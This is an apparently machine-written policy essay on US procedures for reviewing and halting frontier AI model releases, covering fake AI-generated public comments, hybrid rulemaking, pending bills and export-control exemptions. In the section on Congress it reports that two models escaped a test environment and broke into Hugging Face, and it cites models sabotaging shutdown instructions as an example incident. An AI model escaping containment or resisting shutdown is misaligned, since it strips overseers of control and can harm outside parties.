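People faked millions of public comments before AI could write convincing ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

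Fake comments came from both sides. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal. The companies it hired used real people's names without permission, and one used information stolen in a data breach. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments supporting net neutrality. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but three of the hired firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. Three more settled in 2023 for much smaller sums (Insurance Journal, 2023).

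A more recent case involves AI, though nobody outside the campaign knows how much. When Southern California's air quality board was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters in June 2025, it received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises its advocacy platform as AI-powered. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed their comments, but three knew nothing about them, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted in Government Technology.

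The board rejected the fees 7–5. Agency insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, since most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. But about 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances. The staff received only five replies, so they could not tell how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

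AI makes fake comments harder to catch because each one can have different wording. Judge-Lord identifies campaigns by looking for ten-word phrases that appear in at least 100 comments, a method that works well on form letters. An AI model could write 20,000 letters without repeating a phrase. Farrell and Schneier warned about this in 2021 in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, noting that investigators had caught the net neutrality fakes because they were crude.

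An agency can best protect itself from fake comments if it stops treating the number of comments as evidence. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* argues that alarm about fake comments comes from misunderstanding notice and comment. An agency is supposed to decide on the facts and the law, so a million copies of a bad argument should count no more than one. This principle gives less protection when the decision-makers are politicians, as many of the Southern California board's members were. Agencies can also ask a sample of the people named on comments whether they sent them, as the air district did, and refer suspected fraud to prosecutors.

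Someone who wanted to delay a rule could also use AI to write thousands of fake comments, each making a different, plausible technical objection that the agency might have to answer. Agencies already use AI to sort comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) warns that staff may not be able to check the results without reading all the comments themselves, and that a court could strike down a rule if the AI missed an important one. It suggests testing these tools on past rulemakings, where staff already know which comments mattered.

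### AI as help for commenters

AI could also help people who have something useful to say but can't write like a lawyer. Caputo argues that it could translate technical proposals into plain language, identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions, and let people question a huge record easily. In Cuéllar's privacy case, an angry commenter could have used a model to learn that Treasury had no power to repeal the Patriot Act but could audit investigators' requests, and then to help write a comment suggesting such audits.

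Cuéllar's finding about sophistication gives some reason to expect this to work, but it remains a guess. Officials may respond to sophisticated comments because those comments contain facts the agency lacked, and better writing cannot supply those facts. If everyone's comments become polished, officials may also stop treating polish as a sign that the writer knows the subject. And AI models tend to produce answers that users want to hear, so a commenter might get a fluent defense of a mistaken view.

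Rules on model release add a conflict of interest, because many people who want help taking part would ask a model made by a company the rule would restrict. An agency could reduce this problem by offering its own assistant, based on the published record, and letting outsiders test whether it explains both sides fairly.

### What applies to rules on model release

Businesses probably have the same advantage in AI rulemaking, and it may be larger. Commenters need technical knowledge to be persuasive, and the few developers of frontier models have most of it. However, developers of open and closed models want different rules, and so do the cybersecurity firms and hospitals that use these models. Haeder and Yackee expected lobbying to work best when interest groups agree, so these divisions could give an agency more room to decide.

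An agency might also get more information out of developers by starting with a strict proposal. Tai (2019) examined cases involving two financial regulators and a 1984 hazardous waste law. When regulators began further from what the industry wanted, companies supplied more information and the final policy was less favorable to them. An agency could similarly propose government testing for a wide range of models to push developers to produce evidence that some of those models are harmless. This may not work for AI, because a developer might accept a stricter rule to keep its test results private.

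Ordinary people face risks from AI that are spread widely and hard to describe, much like the privacy risks in Cuéllar's case. Groups such as the Future of Life Institute give them more organized help than Treasury's commenters had. But Cuéllar found that interest groups do not always raise the public's concerns, and an organization focused on catastrophic risk might overlook a small business that has lost access to a tool.

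The effect of secret evidence is the biggest unknown. Feinstein and Walters did not ask people about rules based on tests the public cannot see. People might trust such a rule if a judge had examined the tests privately, which would fit Stiglitz's finding about courts. They might instead feel that officials had invited them to comment on a decision they had no way to question.

### Legitimacy without influence

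Comment periods mostly help businesses, yet people think slightly better of an agency that holds one. These findings support a serious objection to public participation: an agency could gain public approval by collecting comments it never intended to use. In Fallon's terms, it would gain sociological legitimacy without moral legitimacy. *Public Pressure*, another chapter by Judge-Lord, describes a similar danger in mass campaigns. When powerful groups recruit the public to create a misleading impression of support, participation may only legitimize what those groups already wanted.

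The best reply is that commenters who fail to change a rule can still make the agency answer a significant objection or risk losing in court. In *Ohio v. EPA*, one objection was enough for the Supreme Court to pause the ozone plan, and the agency might never have faced that objection without a comment period. This reply is persuasive for notice and comment, but not for listening sessions or requests for information, where the agency has no duty to answer.

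It also does little for people who cannot write a significant comment. Some scholars would therefore give them representatives or involve them earlier. Cuéllar proposed a "regulatory public defender", a lawyer who would present the views of a small group of citizens to the agency. Jacobs (2024), writing about energy regulation, favors stronger institutions to represent particular interests, and standing groups of stakeholders that meet outside individual proceedings. *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* (2025) recommends involving the public from the time an agency chooses its priorities until it enforces the rule.

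A public advocate would be especially useful for a release rule based on a classified benchmark. An advocate with a security clearance could examine the tests and challenge them on behalf of people who are not allowed to see them. Feinstein and Walters tested a simpler version, in which an FAA official submitted a comment on the public's behalf. Adding this advocate to notice and comment raised the average score from 4.57 to 4.78, a smaller gain than from reaching out to groups that might not otherwise respond.

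## Could hybrid rulemaking work for model release?

Hybrid rulemaking adds procedures such as a hearing, cross-examination or a mandatory public docket to ordinary notice and comment. It could work for general rules on model release if the agency confines its hearings to disputed facts. It is far too slow for decisions about individual models, which need a separate process that takes only days.

Hybrid rulemaking is a compromise between two procedures in the APA. Notice and comment happens mostly on paper. Formal rulemaking resembles a trial, with witnesses and cross-examination, and the APA requires it only when another statute calls for it. It has a reputation for delay, mainly because the Food and Drug Administration once spent about a decade deciding whether peanut butter had to be 90% peanuts.

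### Bazelon, Leventhal and Vermont Yankee

In the early 1970s, new environmental and safety laws brought the D.C. Circuit many technical disputes that its judges were poorly equipped to settle. Some panels responded by telling agencies to add procedures that the APA did not require. Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal disagreed about whether they should.

Their disagreement is clearest in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Carmakers had asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an extra year to meet new emission limits, and EPA refused because it predicted they could comply in time. Leventhal, writing for the court, worked through the agency's method, found the prediction unreliable and sent the decision back. Bazelon agreed with the result but did not think judges should check the calculations. He wanted EPA to let the carmakers cross-examine witnesses on the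 critical points.

Three years later, in a case about lead in gasoline, Bazelon called it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. Leventhal answered that judges have to learn enough of the science to tell whether an agency has reasoned properly. For a rule based on a cyberattack benchmark, Bazelon would ask whether outsiders had a real chance to challenge the benchmark, while Leventhal would want to read the test results.

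In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court ended the experiment. Nuclear regulators had written a rule on the environmental effects of reactor fuel, including the waste. They held a hearing at which outsiders could speak but not cross-examine the government's witnesses, and they relied heavily on one official's short statement that the waste could be stored safely. Bazelon's panel set aside the part of the rule about waste and suggested several ways to examine the issue better, including cross-examination and access to the agency's documents.

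The justices unanimously reversed, holding that courts generally cannot make an agency follow more procedures than the APA, another statute or the Constitution requires. They reasoned that if judges could decide afterwards that a hearing should have been fuller, agencies would protect themselves by holding something close to a trial every time. The waste rule went back to the lower court, and the dispute over it eventually led to *Baltimore Gas*.

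Courts still examine an agency's reasoning closely under *State Farm*, as Leventhal's approach required, but Bazelon's approach survived only where Congress or an agency adopted it. A developer therefore cannot persuade a court to order a technical hearing on a release threshold just because a hearing would be sensible. An agency could bind itself by regulation to hold one, but it could later repeal the regulation, so only a statute would make the hearing secure.

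### Two hybrids written by Congress

Congress had already written some hybrid procedures of its own. Section 307(d) of the Clean Air Act, added in 1977, covers many of EPA's air pollution rules. When EPA proposes one, it must open a public docket containing the data it relies on and explain its methods, legal interpretations and main policy choices. People can present their views orally as well as in writing, and the docket stays open for rebuttals for 30 days after the hearing. EPA must also add to the docket the drafts it sends to the White House for review and the resulting comments. It cannot base the final rule on anything outside the docket. The section does not provide for cross-examination.

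The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 went further for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which writes rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. A presiding officer holds an informal hearing, and participants can cross-examine witnesses when an important fact is in dispute. In 1980 Congress also required the FTC to publish an advance notice before proposing a rule and to prepare an economic analysis of larger rules.

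Jeffrey Lubbers, a law professor who compared the FTC's rules in 2015, found that those made under Magnuson-Moss had taken more than five years on average, against about three for those made under simpler procedures. The comparison is not entirely fair, because many of the slow rules were also unusually controversial. Individual rules vary widely under both statutes:

| Rule | Statute | Proposal to final rule |
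|---|---|---|
| Credit practices | Magnuson-Moss | April 1975 to March 1984, almost 9 years |
| Funeral prices | Magnuson-Moss | August 1975 to September 1982, 7 years |
| Impersonation of businesses and government | Magnuson-Moss | October 2022 to March 2024, 16 months |
| Greenhouse gases from cars | Clean Air Act | September 2009 to May 2010, 7 months |
| Fine particles in the air | Clean Air Act | January 2023 to March 2024, 13 months |

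The hearings accounted for only a small part of the FTC's delays, though cross-examination usually gets the blame. The funeral rule proceeding lasted seven years and included 52 days of hearings. Much of the remaining time went to a report by the presiding officer, another by the staff, and public comment on both before the commissioners decided. The FTC had also begun more than a dozen ambitious rulemakings within a few years, and industries that disliked them found allies in Congress.

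The impersonation rule was faster partly because few people defend impersonating the government. The FTC found no disputed facts that required cross-examination. It had also changed its procedures in 2021, dropping the requirement for a staff report and giving the commissioners more control over which disputes went to a hearing.

Extra procedural steps also give courts more grounds to overturn a rule. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's "click to cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions easier to end, because the agency had skipped a preliminary economic analysis. Section 307(d) of the Clean Air Act reduces this risk by allowing a court to overturn a rule for a procedural error only if the error was serious and there is a substantial likelihood that the rule would have been significantly different without it.

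The Clean Air Act is therefore the better starting point for AI rules. Its docket makes the evidence public, and its oral hearing adds little time. EPA spent about three years on its fine-particle limit, but more than half of that time passed before it published a proposal, and the hearing comes after the proposal.

### What a release procedure has to settle

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote a useful specification for Tech Policy Press in August. She accepts that the government may reasonably review frontier models before release, and asks whether an outsider could answer five questions about the process:

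1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

She answers the first question by separating the threshold from the test. Export rules have long set public limits, such as on encryption key length, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of capability that lead to review without publishing the test tasks.

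On the second question, she wants release to be the default once the deadline passes. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. The agency would have to give written reasons in each case. The standard is demanding, but under it other developers would have learned most of what they could not work out from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letters to Anthropic.

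### A hybrid for model release

If Congress gave an agency the power to review frontier models for cyberattack risk and told it to answer De Mooy's questions, the agency would need two procedures. It would use a hybrid rulemaking to set the threshold, the test methods and the criteria for early access, and then a much faster procedure to apply the rule to each model.

| Day | Making the rule |
|---|---|
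| 0 | The agency publishes the proposal and its unclassified data, and gives cleared reviewers a classified annex |
| 40 | The reviewers put an unclassified report in the docket |
| 45–46 | The agency holds a technical hearing on disputed facts |
| 76 | Comments and rebuttals close |
| 180 | The agency publishes the final rule and answers significant comments |
| 210 | The rule takes effect |

The annex would contain the benchmark's tasks and detailed results. Outside scientists with security clearances would review it and report whether the public description of the benchmark is fair and whether high scores indicate real danger. Their report would have to arrive before the hearing, or the other participants would have little to ask about.

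The hearing should cover only facts that questioning can settle. Cross-examination is well suited to establishing, for example, whether solutions to 30 of the 100 tasks were online before a developer trained its model. People can argue in writing about questions it can't settle, such as how much risk the country should accept. To save time, a panel could put the participants' questions to witnesses and let lawyers follow up only when an answer is evasive.

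The cleared reviewers are the weakest part of the design. The executive branch decides who holds a clearance, so an administration could exclude a critic or revoke the access of a reviewer who became one. Congress could give the reviewers fixed terms and require the agency to disclose any removal. These measures would make interference more visible but would not prevent it, so a judge should still be able to read the annex privately.

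The procedure for a single model starts when the developer submits it:

| Day | Reviewing one model |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer provides the model, its own test results and its release plan |
| 2 | The agency identifies anything missing |
| 12 | The agency sends the developer its results |
| 17 | The developer replies or offers a fix |
| 20 | The agency issues a written decision; if it issues none, the developer may release |
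| 22 | Time to appeal runs out |
| 29 | A panel outside the agency decides the appeal, after which the developer can go to court |

A restriction would last 30 days from the decision, and the agency could renew it only on new evidence. The agency would publish the outcome and a summary of its reasons within a few days. The public would have no right to comment on individual models, because that would make a 20-day decision impossible. But people would already have commented on the rule the agency was applying.

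Open-weight models need one exception, because the agency cannot recall the weights if it misses its deadline. The agency could extend the deadline for these models once, by ten days, if it explained in writing what it still had to find out.

### Testing the calendar

If a developer releases a new model every 90 days, a 20-day review for a model that passes takes up 22% of the time before its successor arrives. The actual delay could be shorter. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, points out that review can run alongside the testing that developers already do. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a 30-day review on this basis.

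The developer of a restricted model is much worse off. If the agency restricts the model on day 20 and the appeal fails, the developer can't release it until the restriction lapses on day 50, leaving 40 days before the next model. Going to court on day 29 would probably gain only three days, since an emergency order that took 18 days, as Anthropic's did in California, would come on day 47. The appeal panel therefore matters more to this developer than the court does, and it must not answer to the officials who imposed the restriction.

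The slower procedure falls further behind model releases. If the developer releases a model on the day the agency proposes its rule, it will release two more before the rule takes effect on day 210. The rule will first apply to the fourth model, released on day 270. The time needed to draft the proposal would add to this delay.

The agency could write a formula into the rule so that the threshold moves without a new rulemaking. Suppose the rule covers any model that completes at least 50 of 100 tasks and at least ten more than the best model already reviewed. Suppose also that this developer is ahead of its rivals and its scores rise steadily:

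| Day of release | Tasks completed | Does the agency review it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | No, there is no rule yet |
| 90 | 48 | No, there is no rule yet |
| 180 | 57 | No, there is no rule yet |
| 270 | 66 | Yes, it is over 50 |
| 360 | 75 | No, it is 9 above the last model reviewed |
| 450 | 84 | Yes, it is 18 above |
| 540 | 93 | No, it is 9 above |
| 630 | 100 | Yes, it is 16 above |

The formula halves the number of reviews and exempts rivals that are only catching up. But it has to compare each model with the best one *reviewed*, not the best one on sale. Otherwise, this developer could improve by nine tasks at a time and never face another review. Open models would also need their own comparison, since a capability that is tolerable in a hosted model may not be tolerable in one that nobody can shut down.

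After day 630 no model can score ten points higher, so the formula stops working. The agency would need a harder test by then. If the second rule also took 210 days, the agency would have to propose it by day 420, only seven months after the first took effect, so it would be making rules more or less continuously.

Staffing is another problem. If five developers each released four models a year, the agency would have 20 reviews a year without the formula, and releases tend to bunch. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI launched major models 17 days apart. Rasser puts the staff of the Commerce Department's CAISI at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year. Without that money, the agency would either miss deadlines and let models through unexamined or call submissions incomplete to delay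 the deadline.

The timetable also doesn't help when someone finds a flaw after release, as happened with Fable 5. Rasser would give the agency 72 hours to check a reported flaw, then let it impose a temporary measure, and require a written determination within 30 days. He concedes that nobody can evaluate a frontier model from scratch in three days, but the agency would have tested the model before release and would only need to check one specific claim. The measure could be much milder than a shutdown. He suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and restricted access for a dangerous capability whose safeguards people can bypass.

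Critics could fairly object that a 20-day review is longer than OpenAI's 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6. Informal dealings may well be quicker for a company on good terms with the White House. The formal procedure mainly benefits companies that lack such a relationship and customers who need to know when a model will arrive.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed anything like this procedure, but members have introduced several bills that would let officials stop a model. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. It began as part of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft published in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft would have made large developers publish their plans for managing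 catastrophic risk and pay for audits by private verification organizations that CAISI licenses.

A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Republican Chip Roy objected to the draft's override of state laws, calling federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

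The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills so that different committees could handle them. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bills could be combined for a floor vote in December.

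Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. A separate Senate bill by John Kennedy would also require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the bill in September, arguing that Congress should understand the technology first (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

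Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico made public in October. The company declined to say how lawmakers had received it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. A bill that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting in September may overtake all of these proposals. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only one with a chance before 2027.

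| Proposal | Who can stop a model? | On what grounds? | What reasons are owed? | Who reviews the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | A preliminary basis at first, then a full written finding | A Commerce hearing officer, then the federal trial court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already occurred | A report to Congress | The same Secretary, or the D.C. Circuit |
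| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk from one of three listed causes | Commerce must persuade the judge | The judge decides before the halt |
| Hybrid procedure above | The reviewing agency | The published threshold and test results | A written decision by day 20 | An outside panel, then a court |

### Who may stop a model

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set almost the same high threshold. Both concern risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticizes Anthropic's conditions as narrow, and most of that criticism applies to the House bill too.

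A high bar protects developers from officials who overreact, but leaves officials with no formal response to a moderate danger. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, observes that the government would learn about many safety incidents yet could act only on large ones. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, also wants officials to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the jailbreak that led to the June shutdown might well have fallen below the bar.

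Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or causing ten deaths. The bill therefore gives the government no general power to hold back a new model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that even the Hugging Face break-in might not have counted as a covered incident, because it happened during a test. The bill also applies only to companies that offer models through a hosted service or something similar, so it probably would not cover a developer that only published its weights.

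Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that such a power would stop a real emergency. He also told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that companies might treat the government's requirements as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop competing to exceed them. That is a guess about incentives. His point about emergencies is stronger, because the company itself would have to carry out the order and would often notice the problem before Homeland Security did.

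Anthropic's draft would give officials the least power. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only a federal trial judge in Washington could order one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The company has an obvious interest in this arrangement after its experience in June. The arrangement would also have prevented an official from shutting down a model with a letter on a Friday evening.

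But a judge who must decide whether a model poses an imminent risk has a harder job than one who reviews an agency's reasons. This is the situation Bazelon feared most. Waiting for the judge's decision also delays the halt, which is dangerous when a developer is about to publish weights. Anthropic (2026) anticipated part of this problem in the policy framework behind the draft, which suggested that officials might impose temporary measures that would end unless a court upheld them. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

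### Reasons, deadlines and courts

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring the reasoned decision that courts demand under *State Farm*. A final order must set out the facts and main reasons, describe any fix that would remove the danger, and state when the Secretary will lift the restriction. If the department has published test methods, it must apply them and attach the results. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share everything he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.

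The problem is the provisional order that the Secretary could issue first under this bill. The Secretary could issue it on a preliminary judgment, and without advance notice if the danger were too urgent. It could last up to 45 days, and until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. If the Secretary let it lapse without a final order, for example after 18 days, as long as June's export controls lasted, courts could never review it on other grounds.

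A final order would then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times based on new findings. If a developer releases a model every 90 days, even one final order would still be in force when its next model was due. The appeal inside the department is also weak, because the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. De Mooy wanted an appeal to a different authority.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a developer go to court sooner. A company could ask the D.C. Circuit to review an order immediately, or it could first ask the Secretary, within 48 hours, to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer in five days, the request would count as denied. The bill does not require the department to give the company a written explanation, although the department would presumably need one to defend itself in court. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order, which is a serious omission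 for an emergency power.

Both House bills leave important details to rulemaking on short deadlines. Homeland Security would have 90 days to define which companies and systems the AI Kill Switch Act covers and to write the shutdown requirements. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules through notice and comment. EPA took more than 180 days just to get from proposal to final rule on greenhouse gases from cars. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill does little to set up the office that would have to write its rules.

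Supporters answer that private verifiers would do much of the technical work. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing verifiers keeps standards flexible because Congress does not have to write detailed tests into law. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold. But the public would comment on the rules for licensing verifiers, not on each verifier's methods, and the bill exempts the reports verifiers send to the government from freedom of information requests.

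The bill is less flexible about which models it covers. Coverage starts at 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that number by rule but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The public would see final orders but not provisional ones, and the Secretary would have to justify any redactions. Congress would get copies of both within three days. The emergency section lets the Secretary restrict a model for some people and not others, without any criteria for choosing them. De Mooy's third question, about early access, would remain open, and its answer determines which hospitals and security firms get the best defensive tools first.

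The FRONTIER Act does include one protection against the methods that officials used in the summer. No one in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act. But the protection covers only that ground. A future Secretary could instead cite the risk from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and argue that the export control laws still applied and that the Act's hearings, deadlines and written findings did not.

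## When can the government restrict a release without these procedures?

The government can skip public comment in many situations, and in a smaller number it can also avoid defending its reasons in court. Export control is the most important situation where it can do both. Congress exempted export control from most of the APA in 2018, so a company that receives a letter like the one Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic in June 2026 can bring only a few narrow claims.

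| Route | Must the agency take comments first? | Can a court test its reasons under the APA? |
|---|---|---|
| Order about one model | No | Yes, once the order is final |
| Military or foreign affairs function | No | Yes |
| Good cause, such as an emergency | No, but it must explain why it could not wait | Yes |
| Guidance document | No, if officials do not treat it as binding | Only if it has legal consequences |
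| Decision by the President in person | No | No, though people can often sue the officials who carry it out |
| Request that a company accepts | No | Usually not |
| Rule based on classified evidence | Yes, but it can withhold the evidence | Yes, and the judge can read the evidence privately |
| Export control | Not under the APA, though another statute calls for comments on some technologies | No |

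### Foreign affairs, military functions and emergencies

The APA's notice-and-comment section does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency that relies on this exemption can skip the proposal, the comments and the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. Courts can still review whether the rule is arbitrary.

A loose reading of the exemption would cover nearly every rule on frontier models, since nearly all of these models have foreign users and possible military uses. Some courts have read it more strictly. In *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020), the government had restricted asylum for people who reached the southern border through another country, and it argued that the rule would help its negotiations with Mexico. A federal trial judge in Washington struck the rule down. He held that the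 exemption covers only rules that clearly and directly involve foreign affairs, and that an effect on negotiations was not enough.

The current administration takes a much broader view. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function under the APA. If so, a rule about foreign access to American models could be issued without public comment. Judges don't have to accept that interpretation after *Loper Bright*, and it would not cover a rule that keeps a model from American customers.

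An agency can also skip comments if it finds good cause to think they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish the finding and its reasons with the rule. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect an AI agency to rely on this provision, and they cite D.C. Circuit decisions upholding and rejecting its use. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the court accepted that aviation officials could not wait for comments on a rule revoking the licenses of pilots who posed a security threat, even though they issued it 16 months after the September 11 attacks. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the court rejected a rule that let a struggling manufacturer pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke emission limits, because only that manufacturer faced an emergency.

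A threshold for model release would fit *Jifry* better if the agency could point to a specific danger. Agencies sometimes argue that the comment period itself would create one. In the asylum case, the government said that people would rush to the border before the rule took effect, but the judge found that it had little more than a newspaper article as evidence. An agency regulating AI might similarly fear that developers would publish their weights before a threshold applied. That fear is reasonable, but the agency would need evidence, such as a developer's release plans.

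### Guidance that officials treat as a rule

The APA also exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy. An agency could announce, without taking comments, that it will probably hold back any model that completes more than 50 of its 100 cyberattack tasks, as long as officials remain free to decide otherwise in each case.

Officials often come to treat such a statement as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside guidance on monitoring air pollution because EPA expected states to follow it when they issued permits. That made the guidance a rule, so EPA should have taken public comments. A developer could make the same argument about the White House's August 2026 framework if officials punished companies for ignoring it, though the argument would be hard to prove without the framework's text.

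Section 552 of the APA gives developers limited protection, since it generally prevents an agency from relying on an unpublished policy against someone who had no actual notice of it. Officials briefed some developers on the framework in August, so a company they did not brief would have a stronger claim than one they did.

### The President and voluntary compliance

The APA does not cover decisions by the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees living overseas. The Supreme Court found that the Commerce Secretary's report to the President was not final, because the President could still have the figures changed. It also held that the President is not an agency under the APA, because the statute does not mention him and the Court would not assume that Congress meant to include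 him.

A president could order a hold on a model without giving the reasons an agency would have to give. The order would still need a legal basis, and the developer could usually sue the officials who enforced it. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), employers brought such a suit, and the D.C. Circuit struck down President Bill Clinton's executive order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers.

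*Franklin* does not automatically protect decisions under Executive Order 14409, because the director of the National Security Agency, rather than the President, decides which models are covered. The order also describes the process as voluntary, which is a bigger obstacle for a developer seeking judicial review. Courts normally review only final agency action, and a request rarely qualifies under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). In 2012, the D.C. Circuit held that warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration were not final action, even though they threatened enforcement.

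The White House's request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 preview would probably fail this test too. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary pre-release review can be after the export controls on Anthropic, but a court would want evidence of a threat against OpenAI itself.

A coerced company might have a constitutional claim instead. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York regulator could not use threats against insurers to punish the association for its political speech. That case helps an AI developer only if releasing a model counts as speech. Customers face another problem, because the company may have acted for its own reasons. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users could not sue over federal pressure on platforms because they had not shown that the pressure caused the platforms to remove their posts. OpenAI's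 customers would have better evidence, because the company said publicly that it had limited access at the government's request.

### Classified evidence

An agency that relies on classified evidence is still subject to judicial review. In *Jifry*, the D.C. Circuit read the classified evidence against the pilots privately and upheld the revocations. The pilots had received only the unclassified material, so they could not respond to the rest. A judge who privately read the results of a classified cyber benchmark, without help from the developer's experts, would have trouble spotting a flawed test.

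The government can also claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a case if disclosing it would endanger national security. If a judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence, and the judge sometimes has to dismiss the case. The privilege protects particular information, so it would not excuse an agency from explaining, for example, how it chooses which companies get early access.

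### The export control exemption

Export control differs from these routes because Congress exempted the whole activity. Functions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 "shall not be subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706" of the APA (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)). Those sections require agencies to take comments and explain denials, and they provide the right to judicial review. A court therefore cannot apply *State Farm* to an is-informed letter, even if the letter is poorly reasoned.

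Congress left two parts of the APA in place. The exemption in section 4821 does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can request export control documents, though the government can withhold classified material and confidential business information. Congress also kept trial-type hearings for civil penalties, the only formal hearings the export control statute provides. Anthropic gave up its chance at one by obeying the June letter. If it had ignored the letter, it could have demanded a hearing before the department fined it, but it would have risked criminal prosecution.

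There are good reasons for some exemption, since export officials rely on intelligence, negotiate with allies and may have to stop a shipment that is about to leave. But the lack of review also has drawbacks. Moloney (2025), who wants to preserve the department's power over exports, writes that decisions to put foreign companies on its restricted list often lack transparency and take a long time.

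The exemption depends on which statute the government uses. Before 2018, presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main basis for economic sanctions, to keep the rules of a lapsed export control law in force. The D.C. Circuit (2010) noted that IEEPA contains no rule about judicial review and that the APA allows review unless another statute prevents it. If the Treasury restricted a model under IEEPA today, the developer could probably ask a court to review its reasons.

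### The legal basis of the June 12 letter

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two sources of authority: section 4817 of title 50 and a regulation on military intelligence. They differ in what they require him to do before acting.

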